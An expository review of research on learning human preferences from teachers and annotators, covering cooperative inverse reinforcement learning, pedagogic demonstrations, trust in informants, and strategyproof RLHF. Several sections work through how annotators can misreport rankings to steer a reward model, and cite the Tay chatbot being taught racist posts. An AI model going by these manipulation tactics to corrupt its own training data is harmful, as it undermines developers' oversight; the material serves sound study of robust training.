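*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes teaching as a game between a human and a robot. Both receive the same reward, which depends on what they do and on the human's tastes, but only the human knows those tastes. Nobody has to tell the human to teach or the robot to learn, because both get more reward if the robot learns. The robot learns the human's tastes without adopting them, so if it learns that someone wants coffee in the morning, it should bring them coffee rather than start wanting coffee itself.

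In the paper's example, a paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is from 0 to 1. The human makes two items while the robot watches. The robot then makes either 90 items of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.49. Two staples are worth 1.02 and one of each is worth 1, so a human who ignores the robot makes two staples. The robot concludes that the human prefers staples and makes 90, which are worth 45.9. If the human makes one of each instead, her own items are worth 0.02 less, but the robot makes 50 of each, which are worth 50, or 4.1 more than the 90 staples.

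The same calculation shows that a human who thinks ahead should make one of each whenever θ is between about 0.45 and 0.55. A robot that expects the human to maximise immediate reward will wrongly conclude that θ is exactly 0.5, but it will still make the right items.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also ran an experiment in a simulated grid. A simulated human steered the robot for the first half of the time, and then the robot started from a random square and acted alone. The reward was a weighted sum of 3 or 10 features of the robot's location. One kind of demonstrator simply maximised its own reward. In the case the researchers illustrate, it went straight to the best spot and stayed there, so the robot learned where that spot was and little else. The other kind chose the path with the highest value of

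reward along the path − η × (distance from the target features)²

where the target features are those that good behaviour would produce on average, and η sets how much the demonstrator gives up to teach. This demonstrator visited both of the grid's high-reward areas. Across 500 random reward functions, the robot lost less reward after the instructive demonstrations, even though it used a standard IRL algorithm that makes no allowance for teaching.

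The robot learned best from these demonstrations when it expected the demonstrator to be somewhat unreliable. If it expected random behaviour, it learned nothing, and if it expected perfection, it couldn't distinguish between the many reward functions that predicted the same path. No people took part, so the experiment shows that teaching would help a robot but doesn't show whether people teach this way.

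### Gold and silver

A learner can also take the teacher's intentions into account. Suppose a learner thinks a teacher is equally likely to like only gold or to like gold and silver the same amount, and the teacher takes gold. If the teacher isn't thinking about the learner, a teacher who likes only gold always takes it, and a teacher who likes both takes it half the time. The probability that the teacher likes only gold is then 1 / (1 + 0.5), or about 67%.

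Now suppose a teacher who likes both would take silver 75% of the time, to show that silver is welcome too. The probability of "gold only" becomes 1 / (1 + 0.25), or 80%. Taking gold is now stronger evidence for "gold only", because a teacher who liked both would probably have taken silver.

If the teacher wasn't teaching, the learner should have been 67% confident, not 80%. The error grows with repetition. After three gold choices in a row, a learner that assumes ordinary choice is 89% confident that the teacher prefers gold, while one that assumes teaching is 98% confident and so treats a preference for silver as about seven times less likely than it is.

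How much this matters depends on what the learner does next. Suppose it can clear out the teacher's silver. Doing so gains 1 if the teacher likes only gold and loses 3 if they like both, so it is worth doing only if the probability of "gold only" is above 75%. After seeing the teacher take gold once, a learner that assumes teaching will therefore clear out the silver, while one that assumes ordinary choice will leave it alone. The table shows the total result for eight teachers, four of each kind.

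| | Teachers choose in order to inform | Teachers choose without teaching |
|---|---|---|
| Learner assumes teaching | +1 | −2 |
| Learner assumes ordinary choice | 0 | 0 |

Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, prove that in every game with a shared payoff, a learner that assumes teaching when there is none never does better than one that overlooks real teaching. When there is no teaching, assuming ordinary choice is the best response, so a learner that assumes teaching can't do better. Overlooking real teaching is at least as good as having no teaching, because the teacher designed it for a learner that assumes ordinary choice. A learner that correctly expects teaching does at least as well as one that overlooks it, because it responds to the teaching as well as possible. Milli and Dragan conclude that assuming ordinary choice is safer.

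But the theorem ranks the final payoffs, not how much each mistake lowers them. In the table, wrongly assuming teaching lowers the payoff by 2, and overlooking teaching lowers it by 1. If wrongly clearing out the silver lost 2.5 instead of 3, the top row would be +1.5 and −1. Overlooking teaching would then lower the payoff more, although the theorem would still hold. So the theorem is a good reason to assume ordinary choice if the learner mainly wants to avoid the worst outcome, but not if it has strong evidence that the teacher is teaching.

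### What people do when they are showing

Ho and colleagues tested whether people behave differently when they teach. In their first experiment, 60 people moved around a small grid with three possible goals. One group earned a bonus for reaching the right goal, and a second group for how well a partner did after seeing their moves. When two routes were equally short, the second group took the one that made their goal clearer on 61% of trials, compared with 35% for the first.

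In the second experiment, another 60 people crossed a grid with tiles of three colours. Each colour was either safe or cost 2 points per tile, and participants knew which were safe. Those who were showing also received the points that a partner would earn in a different grid after watching them. They visited more of the safe colours and returned to squares they had already crossed 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 for the others. Circling on orange tiles, for example, serves only to signal that orange is safe. A standard IRL algorithm learned the true rewards better from these paths than from the others, even though it assumed that nobody was teaching.

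People gave up almost no reward by teaching here, since stepping on safe tiles lost no points and both groups won about as many points from their own grids. The experiment therefore doesn't show that people will sacrifice reward to teach, as the human does with the paperclips.

Milli and Dragan used the data from the second experiment to compare a learner that assumes teaching with one that assumes ordinary choice. As their theorem predicts, wrongly assuming teaching led to worse results than wrongly assuming ordinary choice. More surprisingly, the learner that assumed ordinary choice did slightly better even with people who were teaching, though that difference could be due to chance.

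One reason is that people don't all teach in the way the model expects. The teaching model fit better for only 70% of the people who were teaching, while the ordinary model fit better for 90% of those who weren't. When Milli and Dragan simulated such a mixture, the learner that assumed teaching became about ten percentage points less accurate, while the other learner's accuracy hardly changed. This explains only part of the result, because the learner that assumed teaching should still have been more accurate than the other. People evidently also depart from the model in ways that nobody has identified.

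A more accurate model of people's behaviour didn't help either. Milli and Dragan show why a model that predicts choices better can be worse for inferring tastes, and their example can be adapted to restaurant orders. Suppose steak lovers and lentil lovers each order their favourite two-thirds of the time and soup otherwise. Lentil lovers are twice as common, but the learner thinks the two groups are equal in size. When someone orders soup, the learner puts the chance that they are a lentil lover at 50%, when it is really 67%. If the learner also falsely believed that lentil lovers order soup two-thirds of the time, it would get the right answer, because its two mistakes would cancel out.

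Milli and Dragan suggest building robots that are easier to teach, which may mean simpler ones. Developers could also use instructions to reduce the uncertainty about people's intent, since the two groups in Ho and colleagues' experiments differed in their instructions and bonuses. They could ask annotators to choose the reply they would want for themselves, or the one that would teach the system most, and then use a model that matches the request. Without such instructions, a learner has to judge from the situation whether a choice was meant to teach. Ho, Cushman and colleagues argue that demonstrations communicate through a shared understanding that the actor means to convey something, which gives a pause or a repetition its meaning. That understanding is missing when a hidden camera records someone in their kitchen.

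An algorithm can also select the lessons, and Larian and colleagues use one to choose both the feedback and the environments in which the learner receives it. If teachers never make mistakes, each choice limits the weights they could give to different features. Suppose a diner picks a dish with 2 more units of richness and 1 less of freshness than the alternative. They can't value a unit of freshness more than twice as much as a unit of richness. If they then turn down a dish with 3 more units of richness and 2 less of freshness, they must value freshness at least 1.5 times as much. These two well-chosen questions narrow the ratio to between 1.5 and 2, but a single restaurant might not offer the dishes needed for both.

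### Learners who can't or won't copy

Even a clear demonstration may be useless to a learner with preferences of its own. In *Learner-aware Teaching*, Tschiatschek, Ghosh and colleagues (2019) mention a vegetarian watching a robot demonstrate how to cook roast chicken. In their simulated grids, the learner copied the teacher as closely as it could while trying to avoid certain squares.

A teacher who ignored these preferences demonstrated the best behaviour for an unrestricted learner, which was usually to collect stars. A learner that avoided the area around the stars earned an average of 0.01 after this lesson. It earned 7.20 when the teacher allowed for its preferences and taught it about rewards it was willing to collect. Both teachers achieved about 8 with a learner that had no such preferences. A teacher who didn't know the learner's preferences could still do well by watching what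 it did after each demonstration and adjusting the next one.

In all these tests, the learner succeeded by earning a high reward by the teacher's standards, and its own preferences only limited what it would do. The demonstrations are also poor evidence of the teacher's own taste, and a learner has to know whom a demonstration was for to interpret it correctly. For example, if a steak lover orders lentils to show a vegan friend which dish to try, someone at the next table will wrongly conclude that the steak lover prefers lentils.

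The teacher and the learner may also notice different things. Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla (2018), in *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations*, consider five squares in a row, with rewards that rise from negative on the left to positive on the right. The learner can tell only whether it is on the middle square. The best behaviour is to go to the right-hand end and move back and forth between the last two squares. But a learner that sees this demonstration notices only how little time the teacher spends in the middle, so it may go to the left-hand end instead, which is the worst thing it could do. A safer demonstration would be to move between the middle square and the one to its right, because a learner that then went the wrong way would lose much less.

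Haug and colleagues measure this danger by what they call the teaching risk. If the learner simply can't see some of the features, the risk is

√(sum of squared weights on the unseen features)

with the weights scaled so that all their squares add up to 1. If two features have weights of 0.8 and 0.6 and the learner can't see the second, the risk is 0.6. The learner's possible loss from copying a teacher is at most this risk multiplied by how much their behaviour differs in all the features. When the risk is high, better demonstrations can do only so much, and Haug and colleagues propose telling the learner about the missing features as well.

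A teacher may also have several learners. In *Class Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learners* (Lopes and Melo, 2019), the learners should all end up with the same goal, but they differ in their abilities or patience. One set of demonstrations can teach them all only if the best behaviour is the same for each. For example, someone who can't hold a toothbrush and the toothpaste at the same time needs a different routine from someone who can. When the best behaviour differs, adding more examples doesn't solve the problem, although it does in some simpler teaching problems.

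Lopes and Melo's method shows the whole class the steps that suit everyone and teaches the remaining steps to each learner individually. In randomly generated tasks with two learners, this took about 30% less effort than teaching each one separately, and both still learned the task. In the toothbrushing task, results fell by up to half when the teacher gave everyone the lesson designed for one learner.

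The difficulty arises partly because these learners assume that whatever the teacher does is also best for them. A learner that knew the teacher was demonstrating for somebody with two free hands could work out the goal and find its own way to reach it. Recordings used to train many different robots would be more useful if they were labeled with who each demonstration was meant for.

### Does the teacher know, and do they mean to help?

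The teachers in these models know what they are teaching and want the learner to succeed. A learner usually has to work out whether both are true. Shafto, Eaves and colleagues (2012), in *Epistemic trust*, model how children could do this while learning what objects are called. An informant who knows the right name believes it, and one who doesn't picks a belief at random. A helpful informant tries to bring the child to share their belief, and an unhelpful one tries to prevent this. The child uses Bayes' rule to estimate the name, the informant's knowledge and the informant's intent together:

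P(name, knowledge, intent | label) ∝ P(label | name, knowledge, intent) × P(name) × P(knowledge) × P(intent)

Suppose there are four possible names, the child already knows the right one, and the informant has a 60% chance of being knowledgeable and a 60% chance of being helpful. For simplicity, assume that these traits never change, that helpful informants always state their belief, and that unhelpful ones always say something else. If the informant gives a wrong name, they could be ignorant, unhelpful or both. The chance that they are helpful falls to 33%, and the chance that they know the answer falls to 44%.

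After three wrong names, however, the chance that they know the answer is back up to 59%, and after ten it is 91%. Someone guessing among four names should be right about a quarter of the time, so a long run of errors suggests that they know the answer and are avoiding it, which a learner that recorded only accuracy would miss.

Shafto and colleagues compared their model with four earlier studies of preschool children. Four-year-olds preferred to ask whichever informant had been more accurate, and stopped preferring their own teacher over a stranger if the teacher misnamed familiar objects. They also favoured labels most of a group agreed on. In the fourth study, by Mascaro and Sperber, a puppet looked under two cups and pointed to the one that supposedly hid a sweet. All the four-year-olds followed its advice at first. After an adult warned them the puppet was a "big liar", 77% chose the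 other cup. Three-year-olds mostly went on trusting it.

The model matched the four-year-olds' choices fairly well, with a correlation of 0.82. The best fit gave four-year-olds a prior belief of 0.6 that people are helpful and three-year-olds a stronger belief of 0.9, which would explain why the younger children ignored the warning. But the younger children may not have known what "liar" means. For the four-year-olds, the researchers represented the warning by setting the prior for helpfulness to 0.1, so the model was almost bound to predict that they would pick the other cup.

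In a later analysis covering a wider range of ages, Eaves and Shafto (2017) again found that children's reasoning about intent develops, but found no appreciable change in their reasoning about knowledge. *Developmental shifts in children's and adults' use of informant accuracy* (2026), however, reports age differences in how people judge informants' knowledge. Three-year-olds showed only limited signs of tracking who had been accurate, while four-year-olds did track accuracy. Adults also considered whether informants' confidence was justified.

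### When intentions change

An adviser's intentions can also change partway through an interaction. Diaconescu, Mathys and colleagues (2014), in *Inferring on the Intentions of Others by Hierarchical Bayesian Learning*, studied this with 16 pairs of men. In each pair, the player repeatedly bet on blue or green after seeing a pie chart of the odds. The adviser had a tip about the outcome that was right 80% of the time, and held up a card to recommend a colour.

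The player gained a point for each correct bet and lost one for each mistake, and earned bonuses for finishing above 65 or 115 points. The adviser earned his largest bonus if the player finished between 35 and 50, and a smaller one if the player finished between 95 and 110. He therefore had reason to help at first, then to mislead the player once the score reached 35, and to start helping again if it passed 50. Players knew the adviser had his own incentives, but not what they were.

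Diaconescu and colleagues compared 12 models of how players used the advice. In the best-performing model, a player estimates how likely the adviser is to give good advice and how quickly the adviser's intentions are changing. When those intentions seem to be changing quickly, the player gives more weight to recent advice and acts less consistently on their own estimate. This model clearly outperformed those with a fixed learning rate, and its estimates matched what players said about the adviser's helpfulness during the game.

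The players also did a version in which the adviser wore a blindfold and drew cards from decks that were right either 80% or 20% of the time. They gave this advice less weight and bet correctly 64% of the time, down from 73%. The researchers think people use advice better when somebody means to give it. But advisers who could choose their cards had been right 74% of the time, and some of the decks were usually wrong, so players may have relied less on the blindfolded adviser's cards because those cards were harder to use.

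*Test-retest reliability of behavioral and computational measures of advice taking under volatility* describes a later version with recorded advice. Participants were told that bad advice could come from honest mistakes or from different incentives, so they had to consider both the adviser's knowledge and his intent.

Systems that learn from several teachers often give each one a single, fixed level of trust. Suppose an adviser is right 90% of the time for 100 rounds and wrong 90% of the time for the next 100. TriTrust-PBRL can reverse a teacher's answers, but because this adviser is right half the time overall, it would set its trust in him close to zero and learn almost nothing from him. A learner that detected the change could follow his advice in the first half and do the opposite in the second.

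## What if teachers misreport their preferences to steer the system?

The advisers who gave bad tips did so because they benefited from it. Annotators may have a similar motive if they care how the system they are training will behave.

In the earlier example with three replies, 60% of annotators rank them A, B, C and 40% rank them B, C, A. B came first, with a total win rate of 1.4 to A's 1.2. The larger group already ranks A first, so its members can't give A any more wins, but they can take wins away from B by falsely ranking C above B. If just over 20% of all annotators do this, which is a little over a third of the group, B's total falls below 1.2 and A comes first.

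| Who falsely ranks C above B | A's total | B's total | C's total | First |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1.2 | 1.4 | 0.4 | B |
| 21% of all annotators, from the larger group | 1.2 | 1.19 | 0.61 | A |
| All of the larger group | 1.2 | 0.8 | 1.0 | A |
| Everyone | 1.2 | 0.4 | 1.4 | C |

The lie works because the reward model gives B only one score, so B's losses to C also lower its standing against A. The liars risk little as long as C is too far behind to win. But if the whole larger group lies, the smaller group, which prefers C to A, gains by also falsely ranking C above B. C then comes first even though everyone prefers B to C, and the larger group gets the reply it likes least.

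### When does lying pay?

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) ask in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* whether a training method can remove annotators' incentive to lie. In their model, each annotator's reward function is a weighted sum of known features, and an annotator who lies answers as though their weights were different. A method is strategyproof if no annotator can expect to do better with false weights than with true ones, whatever the other annotators report. Because this definition concerns weights rather than single answers, correcting a mistaken answer doesn't count as manipulation.

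Annotators can gain by misreporting their preferences when a method estimates each annotator's weights and adds them up. Suppose one annotator cares only about accuracy and another only about warmth. Reply A has 0.5 units of each, and reply B has 0.75 of accuracy and no warmth. If both annotators are honest, A is worth 1 in total and B 0.75, so the system gives A. If the first annotator pretends to dislike warmth as much as they like accuracy, A's total drops to 0.5 and the system gives B, whose true value to that annotator is 0.75 rather than 0.5. Kleine Buening and colleagues give a similar example for a method that prioritizes the worst-off annotator.

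A single liar can also ruin the result for everybody else. Suppose nine annotators each value accuracy at 1 per unit, and a tenth values only rhyme, also at 1. Reply A has 1 unit of accuracy. Reply B has 0.01 units of rhyme and 1.01 of bullet points, which nobody cares about. A is worth 9 in total and B is worth 0.01. But if the tenth annotator claims to value bullet points at 9 and nothing else, B scores 9.09 and wins. The tenth annotator gains 0.01, and the other nine lose 1 each. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that in cases like this, one strategic annotator can make an existing method almost arbitrarily bad.

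A teacher who lies gets this much influence by claiming a preference nine times as strong as anyone else's honest one. In a set of comparisons, the teacher can do this by choosing the reply with more bullet points almost every time. Giving extra weight to strong preferences would help the students who need the Pell Grant information, but it would also reward anyone who fakes a strong preference.

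### What strategyproofness costs

In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite separately proved that if at least three candidates can win under a voting rule and no voter can ever gain by lying, the rule is a dictatorship, in which the same voter's favourite always wins.

Kleine Buening and colleagues show that a strategyproof training method must either obey one annotator or only ever choose between the same two replies. They turn any election into a training problem where each annotator values their favourite reply at 1, their second favourite at just under 1, and every other reply at almost nothing. A strategyproof training method would then give a strategyproof voting rule, which is subject to the same restriction.

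Suppose there are ten annotators and the method always picks the first one's favourite reply. The first annotator values A highly and B nearly as much, while the other nine value B highly and A not at all. The method picks A, which is worth about 1 in total, although B is worth nearly 10. A method that can only choose between two fixed replies does even worse if everyone's favourite is some other reply. With k annotators, a strategyproof method can therefore do k times worse than the best policy.

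Choosing the dictator by lottery doesn't help. Each of the ten annotators might have a different favourite that the other nine find worthless, while all ten like an eleventh reply nearly as much as their own favourite. If each annotator values their favourite at 1, the lottery gives a total value of about 1, when the eleventh reply would have given nearly 10. These are worst cases, and a panel whose members mostly agree would lose much less.

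### Taking the median

Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid the theorem's result by assuming more about the problem. Their method estimates each annotator's weights separately, then takes the median weight for each feature. Suppose five annotators weight humour at −3, −1, 1, 2 and 5, so the median is 1. The annotator at 5 could claim 500 without changing the median. The annotator at −1 wants less humour but could only raise the median, by claiming a weight above 1.

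The estimates are uncertain, so the method considers every set of medians compatible with the data. It calculates each policy's lowest value across these sets and chooses the policy whose lowest value is highest.

If annotators could state their weights directly, none of them could gain by lying. With comparisons, an error in someone's estimated weights can put a median on the wrong side of zero, and a lie might happen to correct for it. The guarantee is therefore approximate. With probability at least 1 − δ, an annotator's gain from lying is at most a constant times

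κ × √((d + log(k/δ)) / n)

where d is the number of features, n is the number of comparisons each annotator makes, and κ is larger if the annotator's comparisons leave some kinds of behaviour poorly tested. Making four times as many comparisons halves the limit. The comparisons have to cover everything the system might do, and not only the best policy, because a lie could push the system in any direction.

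The method also assumes that the system can set every feature independently, for example by becoming funnier without becoming less accurate. The choice between A, B and C breaks this assumption, since a system that gives A more often has to give B or C less often. When the assumption holds, the best policy turns each feature all the way up or down, so only the sign of the median matters and the annotators in effect decide each feature by majority vote.

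A majority vote doesn't account for how strongly people feel. Kleine Buening and colleagues say their method approaches the policy with the highest total value as the numbers of annotators and comparisons grow. But their proof assumes the median taste approaches the average taste, which is wrong if tastes are lopsided. In the Pell Grant example, the median stays at −1 however many annotators there are, so the method would leave the information out, just as ordinary RLHF does.

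Large panels also need a lot of data. One term in the bound on the method's losses grows with k/√n, so if the number of annotators doubles, each must make four times as many comparisons to keep that term the same.

### When people can lie only about direction

Ordinary RLHF is harder to manipulate than these results suggest if annotators can misstate which reply they prefer but not how strongly. An annotator who already picks their favourite every time cannot exaggerate. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that, for a system that samples answers according to their fitted probabilities, RLHF approaches a strategyproof rule as annotators become perfectly consistent. That rule decides each question by the votes on that question.

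The A, B, C example differs because its outcome was a single winner. Suppose the larger group values A at 10, B at 9 and C at 0, and the system has to choose between each pair equally often. With honest rankings, the system chooses A 40% of the time, B 47% and C 13%, which is worth 8.2 on average to the larger group. If 21% of annotators falsely rank C above B, B's share falls to 40% and C's rises to 20%, so the average drops to about 7.6 and the liars are worse off. If the system always gave the reply with the highest reward, the same lie would raise their value from 9 to 10. The lie could therefore help them again if developers train the system hard enough to score highly.

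Real annotators can also exaggerate somewhat. A person with a mild preference might choose a reply 60% of the time if they answered honestly, but could choose it every time instead.

The result also holds only if developers fix each annotator's influence before seeing the answers. That rules out the reliability scores and negative trust values that some systems calculate from how much annotators agree with one another. Annotators who know about such scores can gain influence by siding with the majority on questions they don't care about, then use it on questions that matter to them.

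Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that choosing an annotator at random, the simplest voting rule of this kind, can lose almost all the achievable welfare when a majority with a weak preference outvotes a minority with a very strong one. In the four sets of real choices they studied, the loss was limited because the differences in preference strength were less extreme.

### Paying for honest answers

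Payments can discourage exaggeration. In a Vickrey–Clarke–Groves scheme, a standard tool in economics, each person pays for the loss their report causes others. The annotator who pretended to love bullet points would gain 0.01 and owe 9. Unlike a vote, such a scheme can account for how strongly people feel. But developers would have to charge annotators or dock their pay, and put a price on a chatbot's replies. Rich people would also find it easier to pay for influence. Kleine Buening and colleagues consider payments impractical for many real applications.

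Engineers can also train a neural network to set the rules, as An and Du describe for auctions, by penalising it according to how much a bidder could gain by lying. To calculate this penalty, a program has to search for the most profitable lie. If it misses that lie, the rules look safer than they are, and a bidder could still find the lie and profit from it.

Some payment schemes for annotators target carelessness rather than steering. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) explicitly doesn't assume bad intentions and focuses on random answers from people saving effort. For *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025), researchers recruited 90 annotators online and offered a bonus, worth half the basic payment, for getting check questions right. They chose check questions that a reward model answered with more than 99.99% confidence. The bonus gives people a reason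 to read the replies, but someone who wants to steer the system can answer the obvious questions correctly, collect the bonus and lie about the rest.

Peer prediction pays people for informative answers when nobody knows the right ones. Chen, Feng and Yu (2024), in *Carrot and Stick*, designed a version for comparisons. Suppose Ana compares A with B, one colleague compares C with B, and another compares C with A. Count an answer as +1 if the person chose the first reply in their pair and −1 if they chose the second. Ana's payment is

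(Ana's answer × first colleague's answer) − (Ana's answer × second colleague's answer)

If Ana finds A better than B, that is a sign that A is good and B is poor. She should therefore expect the first colleague to prefer C to B, and the second to prefer A to C. If each expectation is right 60% of the time, Ana earns 0.4 on average by honestly reporting A and loses 0.4 on average by reporting B.

This works only if annotators share a standard. Chen and colleagues assume that everyone's answers are noisy readings of the same underlying qualities, so Ana's own impression is a good guide to what others will say. If she knows her taste is unusual, she can earn more by guessing the majority's answer, so the scheme discourages honest dissent. She might also care enough about the system's behaviour to give up the payment and misreport her preferences.

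Under this scheme, a teacher earns the most by answering honestly if the others do too. Chen and colleagues prove that, among stable strategies that everyone shares, none earns more than honesty, though reversing every answer earns just as much. They also tested the scheme on data about sushi preferences and music listening. The data didn't fully meet their assumptions, but the scheme still gave people a stronger incentive to tell the truth than to lie.

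### Rewarding accuracy with influence

Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, pay annotators in influence instead of money. In each round, which might last a week, annotators state the probability that one reply is better than another, and the system averages their answers according to their weights. Customers then use the trained system, and the developer sees which replies they prefer. After each round,

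new weight = old weight × (1 − α × average squared error)

where the error is the difference between the annotator's stated probability and the customers' verdict, which is 1 or 0, and α sets how fast the weights change. Suppose an annotator believes that a reply has a 70% chance of winning. Their expected squared error is 0.21 if they say 70% and 0.30 if they exaggerate and say 100%. With five annotators and 100 rounds, Hao and Duan's formula sets α at about 0.12. An annotator who always exaggerated like this would end up with about a third of the weight of one who didn't.

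Hao and Duan prove that the system's average performance approaches that of the most accurate annotator, and simulations with randomly generated preferences were consistent with this result. The method needs a later verdict that everyone accepts as the truth. Here the truth is whatever customers like, so an annotator with different tastes would do best to report what they expect customers to choose instead of what they prefer themselves. The proof avoids this conflict by assuming that all annotators expect customers to share their preferences.

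It also assumes that annotators want as much weight as possible over the whole period. Kleine Buening and colleagues think it is more realistic to assume that people care about what the final system does. Someone who wants to steer the system could answer honestly for 99 rounds to keep their weight high, then lie in the 100th and last round.

These different assumptions explain why the two papers reach different conclusions about medians. Hao and Duan prove that taking the median encourages lying, because in their model each annotator wants the system to pick their own answer. Annotators then shift their answers towards the number they expect the others to give, whether or not they believe it.

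### Self-interest and sabotage

A teacher who lies out of self-interest will tell the truth if lying no longer benefits them. A saboteur who wants to damage the system may not care about the consequences to themselves, in which case incentives won't make them honest. Researchers who study malicious corruption usually assume that some fraction of the data is false and look for training methods that still work reasonably well whatever the false data contain.

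The median offers some protection against both self-interested lies and sabotage, since it limits how far a few people can move the result, whatever their motive. It doesn't help if one person controls half the accounts. Self-interested lies may be harder to spot, because the liar only has to lie where it matters. In the A, B, C example, the liars answer two of the three comparisons honestly, and their answer to the third looks just like a sincere preference for C.

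### Do people really do this?

The best evidence about users comes from Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*. They built a music player that chose every song at random, and analysed how 657 people used it in two five-minute sessions. They told half of the participants that they would get personal recommendations at the end, and the other half that the study was about the general population's taste. Before the second session, they told some participants that the algorithm would give more weight to likes and dislikes, and others that it would give more weight to how long they listened.

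People who thought likes and dislikes counted most used them on 11.7 songs on average, compared with 6.4 for those who thought listening time counted most. Expecting personal recommendations added 3.6 likes and dislikes and 3 quick skips. It also made people click more on other controls the instructions never mentioned, so they weren't just doing what they thought the researchers wanted. The promise of recommendations seemed to matter more to frequent users of music services, who have more to gain from good ones.

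This shows that people adapt to an algorithm, but not that they misreport their preferences to it. A participant who clicks "like" more often because it counts may still like every one of those songs, and the researchers did not separately measure what participants enjoyed. The evidence of false signals comes from a survey after the experiment, in which nearly half of the participants said they try to influence recommendations on real platforms, and some said they ignore things they like to avoid getting too much of the same.

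These users mostly want better recommendations for themselves, so they don't object to the system's goal. They mislead it because they expect it to overreact. Cen and colleagues also cite theoretical work by Haupt and others. In that work, users exaggerate how they differ from other groups, and this particularly affects minorities. Someone whose tastes differ slightly from the majority's may have to overstate the difference to be noticed.

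People will also change their choices to influence how an AI system treats others. In *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023) had 213 people respond to proposals for splitting $10. If they rejected a proposal, neither side got anything. Some participants knew their choices would train an AI system they would encounter in a later session. They rejected offers of $3 or less more often than the other participants did, but accepted fairer offers about as often. In a second experiment, people did the same for a system they would never encounter, so they were not acting only out of self-interest.

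Participants received 5% of their earnings from one randomly chosen round out of 24, so rejecting $3 cost them less than a cent on average. This is good evidence that people will change their answers when doing so costs them very little, but it is weak evidence of what they would do if the stakes were higher.

Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024), in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, found the same pattern across five experiments. WashU, the researchers' university, reports in *Humans change their own behavior when training AI* that each experiment had roughly 200 to 300 participants. People who had trained the AI kept up the new behaviour when they came back for another session, although they knew their choices no longer trained anything. The researchers think it had become a habit. If so, a developer can't recover people's ordinary choices just by telling them the training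 is over.

The participants misreported their preferences if the system is meant to predict which offers people will accept. But if it is meant to make fair offers, they may have taught it better than their ordinary choices would have, like the people who walked in circles to show which tiles were safe.

There is much less evidence that paid annotators misreport strategically. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* documents inconsistency among them rather than strategy. An annotator on a flat fee has little reason to lie, and usually can't tell how a developer will combine their answers with everyone else's. Volunteers, however, have manipulated systems on purpose. In 2016, Twitter users taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to post racist and sexist messages, and the company shut it down within 16 hours. More recently, Arena has flagged bots and disruptive voters, though some of these cases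 may be closer to sabotage than to self-interest.

Developers could test their annotators much as Cen and colleagues tested listeners. They could tell half the annotators that their answers will shape a system they will use themselves, tell the other half that their answers are only for research, and give both groups the same comparisons. If the two groups answered differently, the developers would know that at least some annotators were choosing with the system in mind.

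## Whose preferences should count, and on what grounds?

Even if every annotator answered carefully and honestly, a developer would still have to decide whose answers to use. The methods described so far assume that decision has already been made. A reliability score measures agreement with a standard, a relevance weight measures closeness to a target, and other methods weight data by its effect on a target set. Someone has to choose the standard, the target, or the set.

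In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) traces the problem to the distinction between facts and values. People can be wrong about what is good, so studying what they choose or believe can't by itself establish what an AI system ought to do. Training a system on examples of good conduct, which some researchers hope will avoid the need to write down moral principles, still requires someone to pick the examples and decide whether to leave out the conduct of, say, sociopaths.

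Letting the public decide whose preferences count still requires choosing whose views to include. Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that any procedure for combining people's views requires three decisions before it starts: whose views to include (standing), how to measure them, and how to aggregate them. A vote can settle who may vote in future, but only people already entitled to vote can take part in it. Women in the United States, for example, first got the vote when men voted to give it to them.

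How preferences are measured can matter as much as whose preferences count. Baum cites a review of 41 studies of patience, which put people's discount rates anywhere from −6% to infinity. If these are yearly rates, £100 in a year is worth about £106 today at one end of the range and nothing at the other. Some of this variation is because the studies asked about different things, such as money or health, but much of it seems to come from how researchers measured patience. Two developers could therefore study the same public with different methods, and only one of them would build a system that gives weight to the future.

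### Three jobs an annotator might have

Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, argues that developers rarely make clear what annotators are for. Annotators may extend the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time to consider. They may provide evidence, either about facts or about what a community thinks. Or they may have the authority to decide, as representatives of the public. Each role calls for a different way of collecting and using their answers.

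| Role | Whom to select | How to check answers | What disagreement means | What weights depend on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who judge as the designers do | Against the designers' own answers | Error | How well someone predicts the designers |
| Evidence about facts | People who know the subject | Against known facts, or one another | Error | Accuracy |
| Evidence about a community | A cross-section, or people who know the community well | Against the community's make-up | Part of the finding | Each group's share of the community |
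| Authority | A random, representative group | By whether the process was fair | A conflict to settle | What is fair, usually equal votes |

Suppose a user asks a chatbot for the lyrics of a popular song that contains a slur, and the developer wants to know whether printing the word in full is offensive. The developer asks a representative sample of 100 people. Ten belong to the group the slur targets, and seven of those ten find the printed word offensive. Eighteen of the other 90 agree, so 25% of the whole sample finds it offensive.

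If the annotators' job is extension, only the designers' view counts. If the designers consider the slur offensive even in a quotation, the 75 people who disagree are wrong about what the designers think, however sincere they are, and the designers can overrule them. An annotator who agrees with the designers on half of all yes-or-no questions deserves no weight, and the developer could usefully reverse the answers of one who agrees with them on only 10%. Reversing answers would be a mistake if the annotators' own tastes counted.

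The annotators could instead be giving evidence about a fact, such as whether the word will hurt people who read it. Those it targets may know this better than others. If they are right 70% of the time and everyone else is only guessing, the other 90 answers add no information. If seven of the ten say the word hurts and three disagree, the odds that it does are about 30 to 1, assuming even odds at the start and independent judgements. Coyne points out that this role calls for diversity more than proportional representation, because a panel needs people who can recognise each kind of harm, even if they come from very small groups.

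As evidence about the community's views, the result is that 25% of people find the word offensive. Reducing this to a majority verdict of "not offensive" would discard most of what the developer learned. If the developer had recruited 50 people from the targeted group and 50 others, and each group had answered as before, the raw figure would have been 45%. Giving each member of the targeted group a weight of 0.2 and everyone else a weight of 1.8 would bring it back to 25%. Removing annotators who often disagree with the rest would distort the result, because the developer is trying to measure that disagreement.

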